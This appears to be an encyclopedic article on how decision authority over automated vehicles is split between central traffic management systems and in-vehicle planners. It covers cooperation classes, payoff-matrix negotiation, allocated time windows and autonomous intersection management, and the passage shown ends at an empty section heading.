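# Dividing decisions between central traffic management and in-vehicle planners in cooperative automated driving

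## Automated vehicles, traffic management and what it means to share a decision

In cooperative automated driving, automated vehicles exchange data by radio with one another and with roadside equipment, and use it to coordinate their movements. Each vehicle carries sensors and software that can drive it without outside help. A road authority may also run a traffic management system, which is a roadside computer, traffic centre or cloud service that observes traffic and sends vehicles advice, schedules or instructions. Where both exist, engineers and regulators have to settle whether the vehicle's software or the traffic management system decides what the vehicle does. Designs range from those in which the vehicle may decline advice to those in which it follows a path planned by a roadside computer.

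An automated vehicle in the right-hand lane of a city street approaches an obstacle, such as a stationary car. Traffic in the next lane is moving, but no gap is large enough to merge into, so the vehicle has to stop and wait. If a vehicle in the next lane slowed slightly, a gap would open and the blocked vehicle could change lanes without stopping. The blocked vehicle would gain time and the other vehicle would lose a little, but neither can complete the maneuver alone.

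*Cooperative Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (Koopmann, Puch and colleagues, 2020) uses this situation as its main example. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, describes a version on a three-lane road in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). There, a third vehicle also has to cooperate because it could change lanes into the new gap at the same moment.

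### What each side can observe

The in-vehicle planner is the software that chooses an automated vehicle's maneuvers, such as a lane change, merge or left turn, and its trajectory, a planned path with a time attached to each point. The planner is one stage in a repeating loop. Cameras, radar and lidar measure the surroundings, prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, the planner picks a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

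*SAH-Drive* (2025) formulates the planning stage mathematically in a typical way. The vehicle's state at time t is s(t) = (x, y, θ), its position and heading. Its control inputs are u(t) = (v, δ), its speed and steering angle. A model of the vehicle's motion, ds/dt = f(s, u), determines which trajectories are physically possible. From these, the planner looks for the lowest-cost trajectory that keeps the required safety margins from obstacles.

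Some planners rank a fixed list of candidates instead. The one in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) scores 8,192 stored trajectories, plus three that it generates for the scene, and outputs the best. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a second layer of software around the planner checks its proposed trajectories and can reject them. If rejection alone cannot restore safe progress, that layer calls a recovery planner. So even inside one vehicle, the component that proposes a trajectory does not always decide whether the vehicle follows it.

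The blocked vehicle has particular difficulty predicting what its neighbour will do. Its sensors can measure the neighbour's position and speed but, according to ETSI, they cannot measure its route, physical capabilities or comfort settings. Road users compensate by driving more slowly and waiting for larger gaps, which makes the whole road less efficient.

A traffic management system has a wider view than a vehicle. Koopmann and colleagues assume a system that tracks objects within 150 metres of the intersection, receives radio messages from at least 200 metres away, and gets the current and future phases of the traffic lights from a direct link. Such a system can detect a cyclist hidden from an approaching vehicle by a parked van, and it can compare the effect of a maneuver on several lanes at once. Roadside sensors also have limits, and DLR, the German Aerospace Center, lists "dynamic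 blind spots" among the problems it met when it moved driving functions to the roadside. A traffic centre in the cloud may have no sensors of its own at the site and depend on the data that vehicles and roadside equipment send it.

Other information originates in the vehicle, including its route, the braking and steering it can achieve, its passengers' preferences, its manufacturer's chosen safety margins, and the current reliability of its measurements. The vehicle can transmit some of this. For example, it can report a measurement's reliability as a "confidence value", which ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); ITS Framework; Terms, Symbols and Abbreviations* (2026) defines as the estimated accuracy of the measurement at a stated confidence level, generally 95%. This accuracy matters in the lane-change scene because a position error of a lane's width would put the sender in the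 wrong lane on every receiver's map.

The two sides also have different goals. Koopmann and colleagues distinguish global goals, such as higher capacity and fewer collisions, from local goals, which come from the manufacturer's features or the occupants' preferences. A gap that saves time at the intersection overall may still be worse for the vehicle that has to brake.

### Five powers within one decision

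Decision authority is the power to determine what a vehicle does. It is useful to split it into the powers to propose, evaluate, commit to, execute and override an action, because different computers can hold them.

To propose a maneuver, the blocked vehicle can request a gap, or the neighbour can detect the obstacle and offer one. A traffic management system that detects both vehicles can also suggest the lane change to them. The suggestion is a recommendation if the vehicles may decline it, and an instruction if the sender expects them to comply unless they have a justified reason not to. Who proposes affects which maneuvers are considered, since a vehicle will tend to request what benefits itself, while a central system can look for what benefits the intersection.

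Evaluating means judging whether the proposed maneuver is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, give the requesting vehicle a test. It asks for help only if a lane change would benefit it within five seconds, the neighbour's current plan obstructs that change, and the change would become feasible if the neighbour braked at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its speed. This braking slows the neighbour by about 7 km/h and, if the vehicle ahead of the neighbour keeps a constant speed, lengthens the gap between them by nine metres after five seconds. The requesting vehicle can calculate all this, but it cannot tell whether the neighbour's passengers would mind. Koopmann and colleagues instead have both vehicles evaluate the options and exchange their scores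 in a payoff matrix. In a more centralized design, the traffic management system evaluates the options for all the vehicles.

Committing fixes the plan so that others can rely on it. Without a commitment, the blocked vehicle might start moving into a gap that is about to close. In the protocol that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulate, the requesting vehicle repeats its request every 100 milliseconds, gives up after one second without a response, and otherwise sends confirmations until the maneuver ends. Commitment can also be implicit. Maksimovski, Festag and Facchi, in *A Survey on Decentralized Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a scheme in which the neighbour broadcasts a new planned trajectory that leaves room, and the blocked vehicle has to infer that the neighbour has agreed. Vehicles can also be committed in advance, through a standing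 rule that certain kinds of vehicles obey certain kinds of messages.

Executing turns the agreed maneuver into motion, and this step can itself be divided. The motors and brakes are always in the vehicle, but the detailed trajectory can come from either the in-vehicle planner or a roadside computer.

Overriding means stopping or replacing a maneuver after commitment. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the obstacle just as the blocked vehicle begins to move over. The vehicle's own sensors may trigger braking, or a roadside camera may detect the pedestrian first and the traffic management system may cancel the lane change. Loss of the radio link is another reason to override. In DLR's *MAD Urban* project, which moves driving functions to the roadside, the partners planned emergency trajectories in case communication fails. A safe trajectory that a vehicle keeps ready for such a failure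 is called a fallback trajectory.

A single lane change can divide these powers among several systems. The traffic management system proposes it, both vehicles evaluate it, the blocked vehicle commits them both by confirming, the neighbour's planner executes the braking, and an independent safety layer in either vehicle can override. Saying that "the vehicle decides" or "the road decides" leaves most of this arrangement unspecified.

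### Radio links, messages and mixed traffic

V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is radio communication between vehicles and with infrastructure, either directly or through a mobile network. A roadside unit is a radio station at the road that exchanges messages with vehicles and often has sensors and a computer attached. Two families of radio technology compete for the direct link, one derived from Wi-Fi (ITS-G5 in Europe) and one from mobile telephony (cellular V2X). Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, put the number of vehicles with ITS-G5 sold in Europe at more than 2 million, while China and the United States are choosing cellular V2X.

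Three types of message matter most for sharing decisions, and European and American standards name them differently:

- Vehicle status messages carry the sender's own position, speed and heading (Cooperative Awareness Message, or CAM, in Europe; Basic Safety Message, or BSM, in the United States).
- Shared perception messages list the objects that the sender's sensors have detected, including road users that have no radio (Collective Perception Message, or CPM; Sensor Data Sharing Message, or SDSM).
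- Maneuver coordination messages carry planned trajectories, requests and replies (Maneuver Coordination Message, or MCM; Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message, or MSCM).

Another European message type, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), announces events such as roadworks or an accident, and could report the obstacle in the lane-change scene. Maneuver coordination is the least mature of these services. In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) had one vehicle open a gap for another on a proving ground, using messages for which ETSI was still working on the standard.

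All of these services have to work in mixed traffic, where connected automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. ETSI expects vehicles with very different levels of connectivity and automation to coexist for a long time. The equipped share, the percentage of vehicles able to cooperate, affects each message type differently. A status message describes only its sender, so its value depends heavily on how many vehicles send one. Shared perception depends less on the equipped share, as Todisco and colleagues point out, because one equipped vehicle or roadside unit can report many unequipped road users.

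Maneuver coordination between vehicles needs at least two equipped vehicles in the right places. If 30% of vehicles are equipped and they mix at random with the rest, both vehicles in a given pair are equipped in only 9% of cases. In the other 91%, the blocked vehicle cannot negotiate a gap and has to wait for one to appear.

### The four cooperation classes of SAE J3216

SAE International, the engineering society that defined the widely used levels of driving automation, also publishes a vocabulary for cooperative driving automation (CDA), numbered J3216. SAE issued it in May 2020 and revised it in July 2021 and April 2025. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), cautions that its description of cooperation does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. The vocabulary has four cooperation classes, A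 to D. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), part of an EU-funded online taxonomy that reproduces definitions from the 2021 edition, orders them by increasing cooperation.

Class A is status-sharing, with the motto "Here I am, and here is what I see." FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) gives the example of a roadside unit at a crosswalk that alerts nearby vehicles to an approaching pedestrian. A vehicle may use this information alongside its own sensor data.

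Class B is intent-sharing, in which road users or infrastructure share their planned actions. A vehicle may announce a lane change, or a traffic signal its next change of phase. Under the definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), receivers do not have to act on the announcement. If the blocked vehicle broadcasts its plan to move over, the neighbour may slow down or carry on.

In Class C, agreement-seeking ("Let's do this together"), the parties exchange plans and accept or reject them, as in the request and response for a gap. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes Class C from Class B by whose behaviour the plan covers. An intent message describes only the sender's plan, while an agreement-seeking message can also propose what another vehicle should do.

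Class D is prescriptive, meaning "I will do as directed." FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) names transport authorities and fleet operations centres as possible senders. The receiving vehicle's willingness is irrelevant because there is already an understanding that it will follow commands in particular circumstances. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a Class D merge in which infrastructure directs the merging vehicles. ETSI uses the same four classes but interprets Class D more loosely, since its study keeps a check and an acceptance step in the receiving vehicle even for prescriptive messages.

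The classes describe how binding a message is, but not who sends it or how much of the driving it determines. ETSI treats the sender separately. Another vehicle, a roadside station or a central system can each send agreement-seeking or prescriptive messages, which makes six combinations. An instruction to let another vehicle in and a complete trajectory for the next ten seconds could both be Class D.

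### Designs in order of central authority

Vehicles can coordinate among themselves without a traffic management system. When a central system does take part, there are three main designs, each giving it more authority than the one before.

In the first, it sends a recommendation. Koopmann and colleagues' system recommends that the neighbour slow down and the blocked vehicle change lanes, and each vehicle then decides whether to do so. They chose this design partly because manufacturers commonly insist that the vehicle's own controller make every safety-critical driving decision.

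In the second, the system allocates each vehicle a time window, the interval in which it may occupy a conflict zone. A conflict zone is an area of road that the paths of two road users both cross. In the lane-change scene, it is the stretch of the next lane beside the obstacle. If the blocked vehicle's window runs from second 6 to second 9, it may enter that stretch from second 6 and must clear it by second 9. The neighbour's window might open at second 10, which leaves one second for errors. Each vehicle still chooses its own speed and path within those limits. Maksimovski and colleagues describe a reservation message that contains the necessary information: the start and length of the reserved area, the time interval and the speed. In their example vehicles send it to one another, but a central system can allocate the same quantities.

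In the third design, the traffic management system plans the vehicle's trajectory. *Managed automated driving* (Weimer, Ulrich and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the usual forms of cooperative driving, in which infrastructure gives light support and "the brain" stays in the vehicle. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)* (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, 2026) presents a real-world demonstration of the design.

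The table shows where the five powers typically sit in each design. Individual systems depart from it.

| Power | Recommendation | Allocated time window | Planned trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Traffic management system | Vehicle requests a window, or the system assigns one | Traffic management system |
| Evaluating | Each vehicle | System checks that windows do not clash; vehicle checks that it can meet its own | Mainly the system; the vehicle may check the result |
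| Committing | The vehicles, by agreement | System, when it grants the window | System, under a prior arrangement with the vehicle |
| Executing | In-vehicle planner | In-vehicle planner | System computes the trajectory; the vehicle's controller follows it |
| Overriding | Vehicle | Vehicle; the system may also withdraw the window | Vehicle, through a fallback trajectory; the system may also send a new trajectory |

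A vehicle can switch between arrangements during a trip. DLR's *Autonomous mobility is researched and tested at the Lower Saxony Test Bed* describes the Braunschweig field test, in which roadside computers took over as the vehicle approached an intersection and returned control to the onboard system on the far side.

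## Central recommendation, evaluation in each vehicle

In Koopmann and colleagues' design, the traffic management system recommends a maneuver to a pair of automated vehicles, which exchange scores and use a rule from game theory to decide whether to go ahead. The researchers work at OFFIS, a computer science institute in Oldenburg, and developed the design for the project Digitaler Knoten 4.0 ("digital junction 4.0"). DLR led the project, which had 5.8 million euros in federal funding according to TU Braunschweig (2019), a project partner.

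### Why the vehicles decide

Koopmann and colleagues give two reasons. First, the intersection's controller cannot command everyone who uses the intersection. Cyclists and pedestrians do not receive radio instructions, and the researchers assume that most human-driven cars cannot receive them either. Second, manufacturers require safety-critical decisions to stay in the vehicle, and the legal situation reinforces this rule. Outside information may widen the vehicle's "field of view" and raise its confidence in its own assessment, but an outside request may change how the vehicle drives only if it fits the vehicle's local goals.

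A central system that can command only the equipped vehicles could still plan around everyone else. The rule about safety-critical decisions excludes this, but Koopmann and colleagues assume that rule without arguing for it.

### From subscription to execution

A vehicle first subscribes to the service. It sends the traffic management system an ID, its intended direction (left, right or straight on) and the lane in which it wants to leave the intersection. The system replies with the current and coming phases of the traffic lights, a digital map, and the obstacles and moving road users it has detected.

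This exchange has to finish at least 150 metres before the stop line. At 50 km/h, the top speed of automated vehicles in the design, a vehicle covers 150 metres in 10.8 seconds, so the remaining steps must fit into that time unless it slows or stops. With a radio range of 200 metres, the vehicle has 50 metres, or 3.6 seconds, to subscribe. A vehicle that misses the deadline crosses the intersection without the system's help.

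As the vehicles approach, the system predicts their movements and searches for conflicts that a cooperative maneuver could resolve. In the lane-change scene, it detects the blocked vehicle heading for the obstacle and the neighbour in the next lane. It checks that both are connected automated vehicles, then selects strategies for each. These can come from a catalogue based on expert knowledge and feedback from earlier vehicles. The blocked vehicle can keep going and change lanes, or slow down and stay in its lane. The neighbour stays in its lane and can slow down or keep its speed.

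The system sends both vehicles a payoff matrix, a table with a row for each of the blocked vehicle's strategies and a column for each of the neighbour's. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one participant. The cells are still empty. The system also recommends the combination it rates best for the intersection as a whole, in this case the lane change with the neighbour slowing down.

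Each vehicle then enters its own payoff in all four cells, based on its own information about the traffic. Koopmann and colleagues leave the formula to the manufacturer but expect it to combine assessments of safety and efficiency, and it can also include local goals. The vehicles exchange their half-filled matrices, and each merges the two into a complete one. Since both apply the same rule to the same payoffs, they reach the same decision without further messages. The traffic management system also receives the payoffs and can use them to improve its predictions, but it does not take part in the decision.

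Koopmann and colleagues treat a positive decision as a binding contract. Each vehicle updates its picture of the surroundings, and its planner carries out the vehicle's part of the maneuver. For extra safety, the researchers suggest that the vehicles could agree on time limits or reserve a stretch of lane in advance. The system may recommend further maneuvers until the vehicles leave the intersection.

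### Deciding with the payoff matrix

The decision rule uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one per participant, in which nobody could raise their payoff by changing only their own strategy. Koopmann and colleagues illustrate it with the following payoffs, with the blocked vehicle's first and the neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour slows down | Neighbour keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
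| **Blocked vehicle changes lanes** | (4, 2) | (3, −2) |
| **Blocked vehicle slows and stays in lane** | (−2, 1) | (1, 0) |

To test a cell, switch one vehicle's strategy, hold the other's fixed, and see whether the first vehicle's payoff rises.

| Cell | Blocked vehicle switches alone | Neighbour switches alone | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4 falls to −2 | 2 falls to −2 | Yes |
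| (3, −2) | 3 falls to 1 | −2 rises to 2 | No |
| (−2, 1) | −2 rises to 4 | 1 falls to 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | 1 rises to 3 | 0 rises to 1 | No |

The recommended lane change is the only equilibrium. With these numbers, the blocked vehicle is better off changing lanes and the neighbour is better off slowing down, whatever the other vehicle does.

The two vehicles cooperate if the matrix has exactly one Nash equilibrium and it matches the recommendation. If there are several, they reject the cooperation for safety reasons, because they might act on different ones. They also reject it if there is none. Koopmann and colleagues do not specify what happens when a single equilibrium differs from the recommendation. Presumably the vehicles then carry on without cooperating.

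However, when Koopmann and colleagues explain the decision step, they describe the equilibrium as the combination with the highest payoffs for both vehicles, which is a different test. A cell with both vehicles' highest payoffs in the matrix is always a Nash equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria too. There can also be an equilibrium when no cell is best for both vehicles. The difference doesn't show in the published example because (4, 2) passes both tests.

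Changing two payoffs shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose the blocked vehicle scores a lane change without a proper gap at −3 instead of 3, because it would be dangerous, and the neighbour scores slowing down for a vehicle that stays in its lane at −1 instead of 1, because it would lose time for nothing. Both new values are at least as plausible as the originals. Now (1, 0), where neither vehicle cooperates, is a second equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. The equilibrium rule then makes the vehicles refuse a lane change that both prefer to every alternative, while a rule based on the highest payoffs would accept it.

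The two rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the neighbour's payoff for the completed lane change in the original matrix is lowered from 2 to −1, the lane change is still the only equilibrium, because the neighbour would score −2 by keeping its speed while the blocked vehicle moved over. The equilibrium rule therefore commits the neighbour to an outcome worth −1, although the neighbour would have scored 0 if neither vehicle had cooperated. The highest-payoff rule would reject the maneuver. An implementer must pick one rule, and the choice affects how often vehicles cooperate and whether cooperation can leave one of them worse off.

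Koopmann and colleagues require the vehicles to send their evaluations almost simultaneously, and neither may use the other's scores to set its own. Game theorists call this a static game. A vehicle that saw the other's scores early could adjust its own to get the result it wanted. In the matrix with two equilibria, if the blocked vehicle reported 3 instead of −3 for the lane change without a gap, the lane change would become the only equilibrium and the neighbour would have to slow down. Simultaneous exchange makes this harder, but a vehicle could still exaggerate its scores from the start.

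### Simulation of a Braunschweig intersection

Koopmann and colleagues tested a simplified version in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, using a model of DLR's research intersection in Braunschweig. The model reproduces the real lanes and traffic lights. They took vehicle arrivals from an hour of recorded traffic and placed one stationary vehicle on the western approach and another on the southern to make lane changes necessary.

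The researchers raised the equipped share of passenger cars from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, leaving trucks unequipped. For each share they ran the hour ten times with different cars equipped, both with and without cooperation. Each setting therefore covered about 19,200 motor vehicles, along with 1,200 cyclists and 1,860 pedestrians.

Automated cars drove at up to 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, and human-driven cars at up to 60 km/h with a reaction time of one second. Each automated car based its evaluation on simulated sensors and a random number between 0 and 1 that represented its general willingness to cooperate. The cars exchanged their matrices through direct software calls, so the simulation did not include radio delays.

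The number of cooperating vehicles rose from 2 when 10% of vehicles were equipped to 500 when all were, which corresponds to 250 lane changes. Mean crossing time fell as the equipped share rose, even without cooperation. Cooperation shortened it slightly further, but only above a 50% share. At lower shares, cooperation could make crossings longer, by 0.24 seconds on average at 30%.

The lane changes alone are unlikely to explain that increase. If the number of equipped pairs grows with the square of the share, about 45 vehicles would cooperate at a 30% share. An extra 0.24 seconds for each of 19,200 vehicles adds up to about 4,600 seconds, or roughly 100 seconds per cooperating vehicle, which is far more than the delay caused by letting another car in.

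Koopmann and colleagues describe two side effects that could be responsible, either of which could easily outweigh a quarter of a second. A slightly later arrival can make a vehicle miss a green light and wait up to 50 seconds. SUMO also varied some settings of newly created vehicles according to the traffic, and a single lane change on the southern approach visibly changed the results on the western one.

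Most of the cooperation took place on the western approach. There, the median change in crossing time for cooperating vehicles was close to zero at every share, although the larger gains tended to exceed the larger losses. Gains and losses among the other vehicles roughly cancelled out. Koopmann and colleagues call the results preliminary and consider the set-up useful only for demonstration. They compared crossing times, so the simulation provides no evidence on whether the design makes intersections safer.

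### Arguments for the design and its limits

The case for deciding in the vehicle therefore rests more on the structure of the design than on measured benefits. Each vehicle transmits only the scores in its payoff matrix, so it can account for its braking ability and its passengers' preferences without disclosing them. The equilibrium test compares a vehicle's scores only with that same vehicle's other scores, so manufacturers do not need a common unit, although differences in how they score can still change the outcome. If the central system fails before the vehicles have agreed on a maneuver, they lose the benefits of cooperation but can still drive.

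The neighbour also needs a reason to agree. In the example, its payoff is 2 for letting the blocked vehicle in and 0 for driving on undisturbed. Koopmann and colleagues do not derive these numbers, and their simulation uses a random willingness to cooperate instead. A vehicle that counted only its own travel time would prefer to drive on. The system bases its recommendation on the benefit to the whole intersection, but that benefit affects the vehicles' payoffs only if the manufacturers include it.

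The number of strategy combinations also limits this approach. The worked procedure covers two vehicles with two strategies each, but a real neighbour could brake gently or hard, and a blocked vehicle could accelerate as it changes lanes. Each additional vehicle multiplies the number of combinations. Five vehicles with four strategies each would produce 4⁵ = 1,024, and every vehicle would have to score all of them within seconds.

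Choosing the wrong pair can also waste an opportunity. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated lane changes on a six-lane highway where vehicles negotiated without a central system. The requesting vehicle first checked whether the nearest vehicle behind it in the target lane could open a usable gap and, if not, checked the ones farther back.

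Between 20 and 30% of the negotiations involved the second vehicle behind, and only about 0.5% involved the third. The success rate was about the same as when vehicles could negotiate only with the nearest one. A traffic management system could run the same search before sending its recommendation. Doing so would add possible partners without enlarging the matrix.

Vehicles may fail to complete a maneuver even after making a binding agreement. In their simulations of intent-sharing, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues count failed execution separately from failed negotiation, because an agreed lane change can run out of time or the requesting vehicle may have to change its plan when traffic behaves unexpectedly. The contract that vehicles make in Koopmann and colleagues' work would need terms for ending it in such cases.

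### Tests with real vehicles

According to DLR's *Schlussbericht des Verbundes ViVre* (2022), the final report of a follow-up project, the partners in Digitaler Knoten 4.0 defined separate radio messages for recommendations, decisions and intentions, and tested selected maneuvers in real traffic in Braunschweig. In the cases they analysed, connecting the automated vehicles made traffic more efficient than either manual driving or automation alone, with no loss of safety. That finding applies to the project's whole cooperation concept, so it does not show how well the payoff matrix works.

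The follow-up project, ViVre, gave the traffic management system more authority. In one of its designs, a pedestrian requests a temporary crossing by smartphone. The system informs the approaching automated vehicles, which have to stop in front of the crossing and do not score the proposal. It lets the pedestrian cross only if all of the vehicles have confirmed receipt in time.

In *Negotiation of Cooperative Maneuvers for Automated Vehicles*, Heß, Lattarulo and Pérez had two real vehicles negotiate a lane change on a proving ground without a central system. One vehicle came from DLR and the other from the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, and they had different hardware and software. The faster vehicle planned to move into the slower one's lane, ahead of it, before reaching an obstacle. It sent a request to reserve a stretch of that lane for three seconds, starting on average 5.8 seconds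 after the request. The slower vehicle checked whether it could keep that stretch clear and replied in 0.47 seconds on average.

The vehicle asked to make room agreed in all ten runs and braked at up to 2.5 m/s². In the run that Heß and colleagues describe in detail, the lane change was complete 8.5 seconds after the request. That would fit into the 10.8 seconds available in Koopmann and colleagues' design, although the test vehicles drove at no more than 8 m/s (29 km/h).

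The procedure also handles lost messages more safely than an exchange of scores does. A vehicle declines by sending nothing, and the requesting vehicle treats silence as refusal. If an acceptance gets lost, the requesting vehicle may wait unnecessarily, but it cannot wrongly infer an agreement. When vehicles exchange scores to build a payoff matrix, one vehicle's scores might arrive while the other's get lost. The vehicle with the complete matrix could then infer that both had agreed, while the other would have only its own scores. To guard against this, the blocked vehicle could wait for the neighbour's confirmation before moving over.

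Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, tested central proposals on a public road. A computer near a T-junction without traffic lights in Ulm-Lehr combined data from roadside sensors and planned the order in which three automated vehicles should cross. It sent each vehicle time windows for passing up to two points on its route. The vehicles planned their own motion and checked whether they could meet the windows safely. This check is narrower than a payoff matrix because it leaves out whether a vehicle benefits from complying.

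Klimke and colleagues tested a maneuver in which a vehicle with right of way gave way so that two others could cross at the same time. They compared 32 coordinated runs with five under the normal priority rules. The two vehicles that went first each saved about 7 seconds, and the third rarely lost more than 2. Together the three vehicles saved roughly 12 seconds, but the one that gave way got nothing in return. If it could refuse based on its own travel time, it would have no reason to take part.

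Klimke and colleagues assessed safety margins only in simulation, because the planners in the road vehicles were not yet tuned to meet the time windows exactly. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict zone and the next entering it. In fully automated traffic, this time fell below one second in 3.8% of scenarios without cooperation, 7.3% with a planner trained by trial and error, and 35.1% with a planner that searched for the most efficient crossing order. The second planner saved more time but treated a gap of zero seconds as safe. The researchers regard the figures only as trends. Still, a vehicle that checked only whether it could meet its window might accept a very small margin.

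Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, extended the search-based planner to 13 simulated locations, including seven roundabouts and a road narrowing. It ranks possible crossing orders by their predicted time loss:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ ∫ (1 − vᵢ(t) / vmax,ᵢ(t)) dt

Here vᵢ is the speed of vehicle i, vmax,ᵢ is the speed limit where it is driving, and wᵢ is its weight. A vehicle with a weight of 1 that drives at half the speed limit for four seconds adds two seconds to the total. The sum includes human-driven vehicles, so the planner does not simply shift delay onto them.

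Mertens and Buchholz found significant efficiency gains at an equipped share of 40%, where Koopmann and colleagues had found none. The two simulations differ in junctions, traffic and planning methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting vehicles evaluate proposals. Vehicles can reject proposals in Mertens and Buchholz's design too, where a single rejection cancels the maneuver for every vehicle involved and restarts planning.

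## Central allocation of crossing times, with driving left to the vehicle

The Ulm-Lehr tests used the second main design, in which the traffic management system allocates time windows and each vehicle decides how to meet its own.

### What a time window leaves open

Suppose a car is 70 metres from a conflict zone and travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). At constant speed it would arrive after 5.0 seconds. If its time window opens at 6.0 seconds, it has to average 42 km/h to arrive just as the window opens, which it can do in many ways. The table shows three. The last column assumes that the car keeps its entry speed and must cover 20 metres before its rear leaves the zone.

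| How the car slows down | Braking | Speed on entry | Rear leaves the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once, then holds its speed | 2 m/s² for 1.2 s | 41 km/h | 7.8 s |
| Brakes evenly all the way | 0.7 m/s² for 6 s | 34 km/h | 8.1 s |
| Keeps its speed for 3 s, then brakes | 3 m/s² for 3 s | 18 km/h | 10.0 s |

If the window has no closing time, all three options are acceptable and the car does not need to report its choice to the traffic management system. If the window closes at 8.0 seconds, the second option works only if the car speeds up again inside the zone. The third fails because even if the car then accelerates at 2 m/s², it leaves the zone at 8.6 seconds. Narrowing the window brings it closer to prescribing a trajectory.

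### Autonomous intersection management

The first research on this division of labour anticipated a future in which nearly all vehicles would drive themselves. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed replacing traffic lights with a booking system. They had published a prototype in 2004. Their design, known as AIM, became the reference point for later work.

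An approaching vehicle sends a request to the intersection manager, a program responsible for that intersection. The request contains the vehicle's expected arrival time and speed, its planned exit direction, its size, and its limits for acceleration and braking. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the vehicle's path across them in small time steps. If another vehicle has already reserved one of the tiles for the time when this vehicle would need it, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation. The manager handles requests first come, first served, and no vehicle may enter without a reservation. A vehicle that receives a refusal slows down and tries again within half a second.

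Under this rule, a car at the back of a lane could reserve tiles that the car at the front needed, blocking both. To prevent this, the manager estimates each vehicle's distance from the intersection by multiplying its proposed arrival speed by the time left until arrival. After refusing one vehicle, it rejects requests from vehicles farther back in the same lane until the one in front has had a chance to reserve.

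Tile size also affects delays. With two lanes in each direction, a 3 × 3 grid caused longer delays than a 2 × 2 grid because vehicles travelling in opposite directions competed for the middle row, although their paths never met. As well as tile reservations, Zhong, Nejad and Lee's survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) lists reservations for the whole intersection, for the individual points where paths cross, and for the space around each vehicle.

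In simulations with one lane in each direction and about one vehicle arriving per second, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all over capacity, while AIM with a 2 × 2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. With three lanes in each direction and turning traffic, AIM's average delay reached 0.35 seconds. All vehicles in these tests were automated and followed the protocol.

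AIM leaves a vehicle less freedom than the time window in the example above. The vehicle chooses how to approach, but the manager fixes its acceleration inside the intersection. The manager first simulates a crossing at full acceleration, then one at constant speed, and refuses the request if neither fits. Dresner and Stone considered letting vehicles choose their own acceleration but rejected the idea because the manager would then have to keep space free for every way a vehicle might cross.

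A vehicle with a reservation also ignored other vehicles that its sensors detected in the intersection, because crossings were so tightly packed that ordinary collision warnings would have gone off constantly. Dresner and Stone tested what would happen if one vehicle suddenly stopped there. On roads with six lanes in each direction, more than 70 vehicles crashed within a minute if the manager did nothing. In other tests, the manager stopped granting reservations and broadcast an emergency message, and vehicles then relied on their sensors again. The average number of vehicles that crashed fell to one or two.

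### Human drivers and Hybrid AIM

Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for human drivers but let an automated vehicle cross on red if it obtained a reservation that avoided every path open to vehicles with a green light. When fewer than 10% of drivers were human, the lights could give green to a single lane at a time, which freed most of the intersection for reservations but made human drivers wait much longer at low traffic levels.

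Stone later returned to these results with Guni Sharon. In *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017), they concluded that AIM offers little or no improvement over traffic signals when less than 90% of vehicles are automated. With ordinary green phases, the paths reserved for possible human drivers block almost every movement an automated vehicle could make on red except a right turn. Where human drivers may also turn right on red, as in much of the United States, automated vehicles can lose even that advantage.

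Hybrid AIM adds sensors that count the vehicles approaching in each lane. If the sensors detect more vehicles in a lane than have sent requests, the manager assumes that at least one has a human driver and keeps that lane's green paths clear. If every vehicle has sent a request, the manager can offer those paths to other vehicles. If a request is lost, the manager treats the automated vehicle as human-driven, which causes delay but is safe. The method requires human drivers to stay in their lanes once they are within sensor range.

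Hybrid AIM shortened delays for automated vehicles even when they made up only 1% of traffic, but its effect on congestion was much smaller. At a four-way intersection with 600 vehicles per hour arriving in each lane, throughput rose from 4,989 vehicles per hour with signals alone to 5,065 with a 10% automated share and 5,367 with 50%. Allowing vehicles to turn from more lanes raised throughput to 6,242 without any automated vehicles, a larger gain than automating half the traffic.

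In *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (2022), Parks-Young and Sharon extend Hybrid AIM to signals that adjust their green phases to traffic. In an accompanying *Technical Report* (2022), they criticize research on intersection management for typically ignoring human drivers and relying on simplistic simulations.

### Fixing only the order

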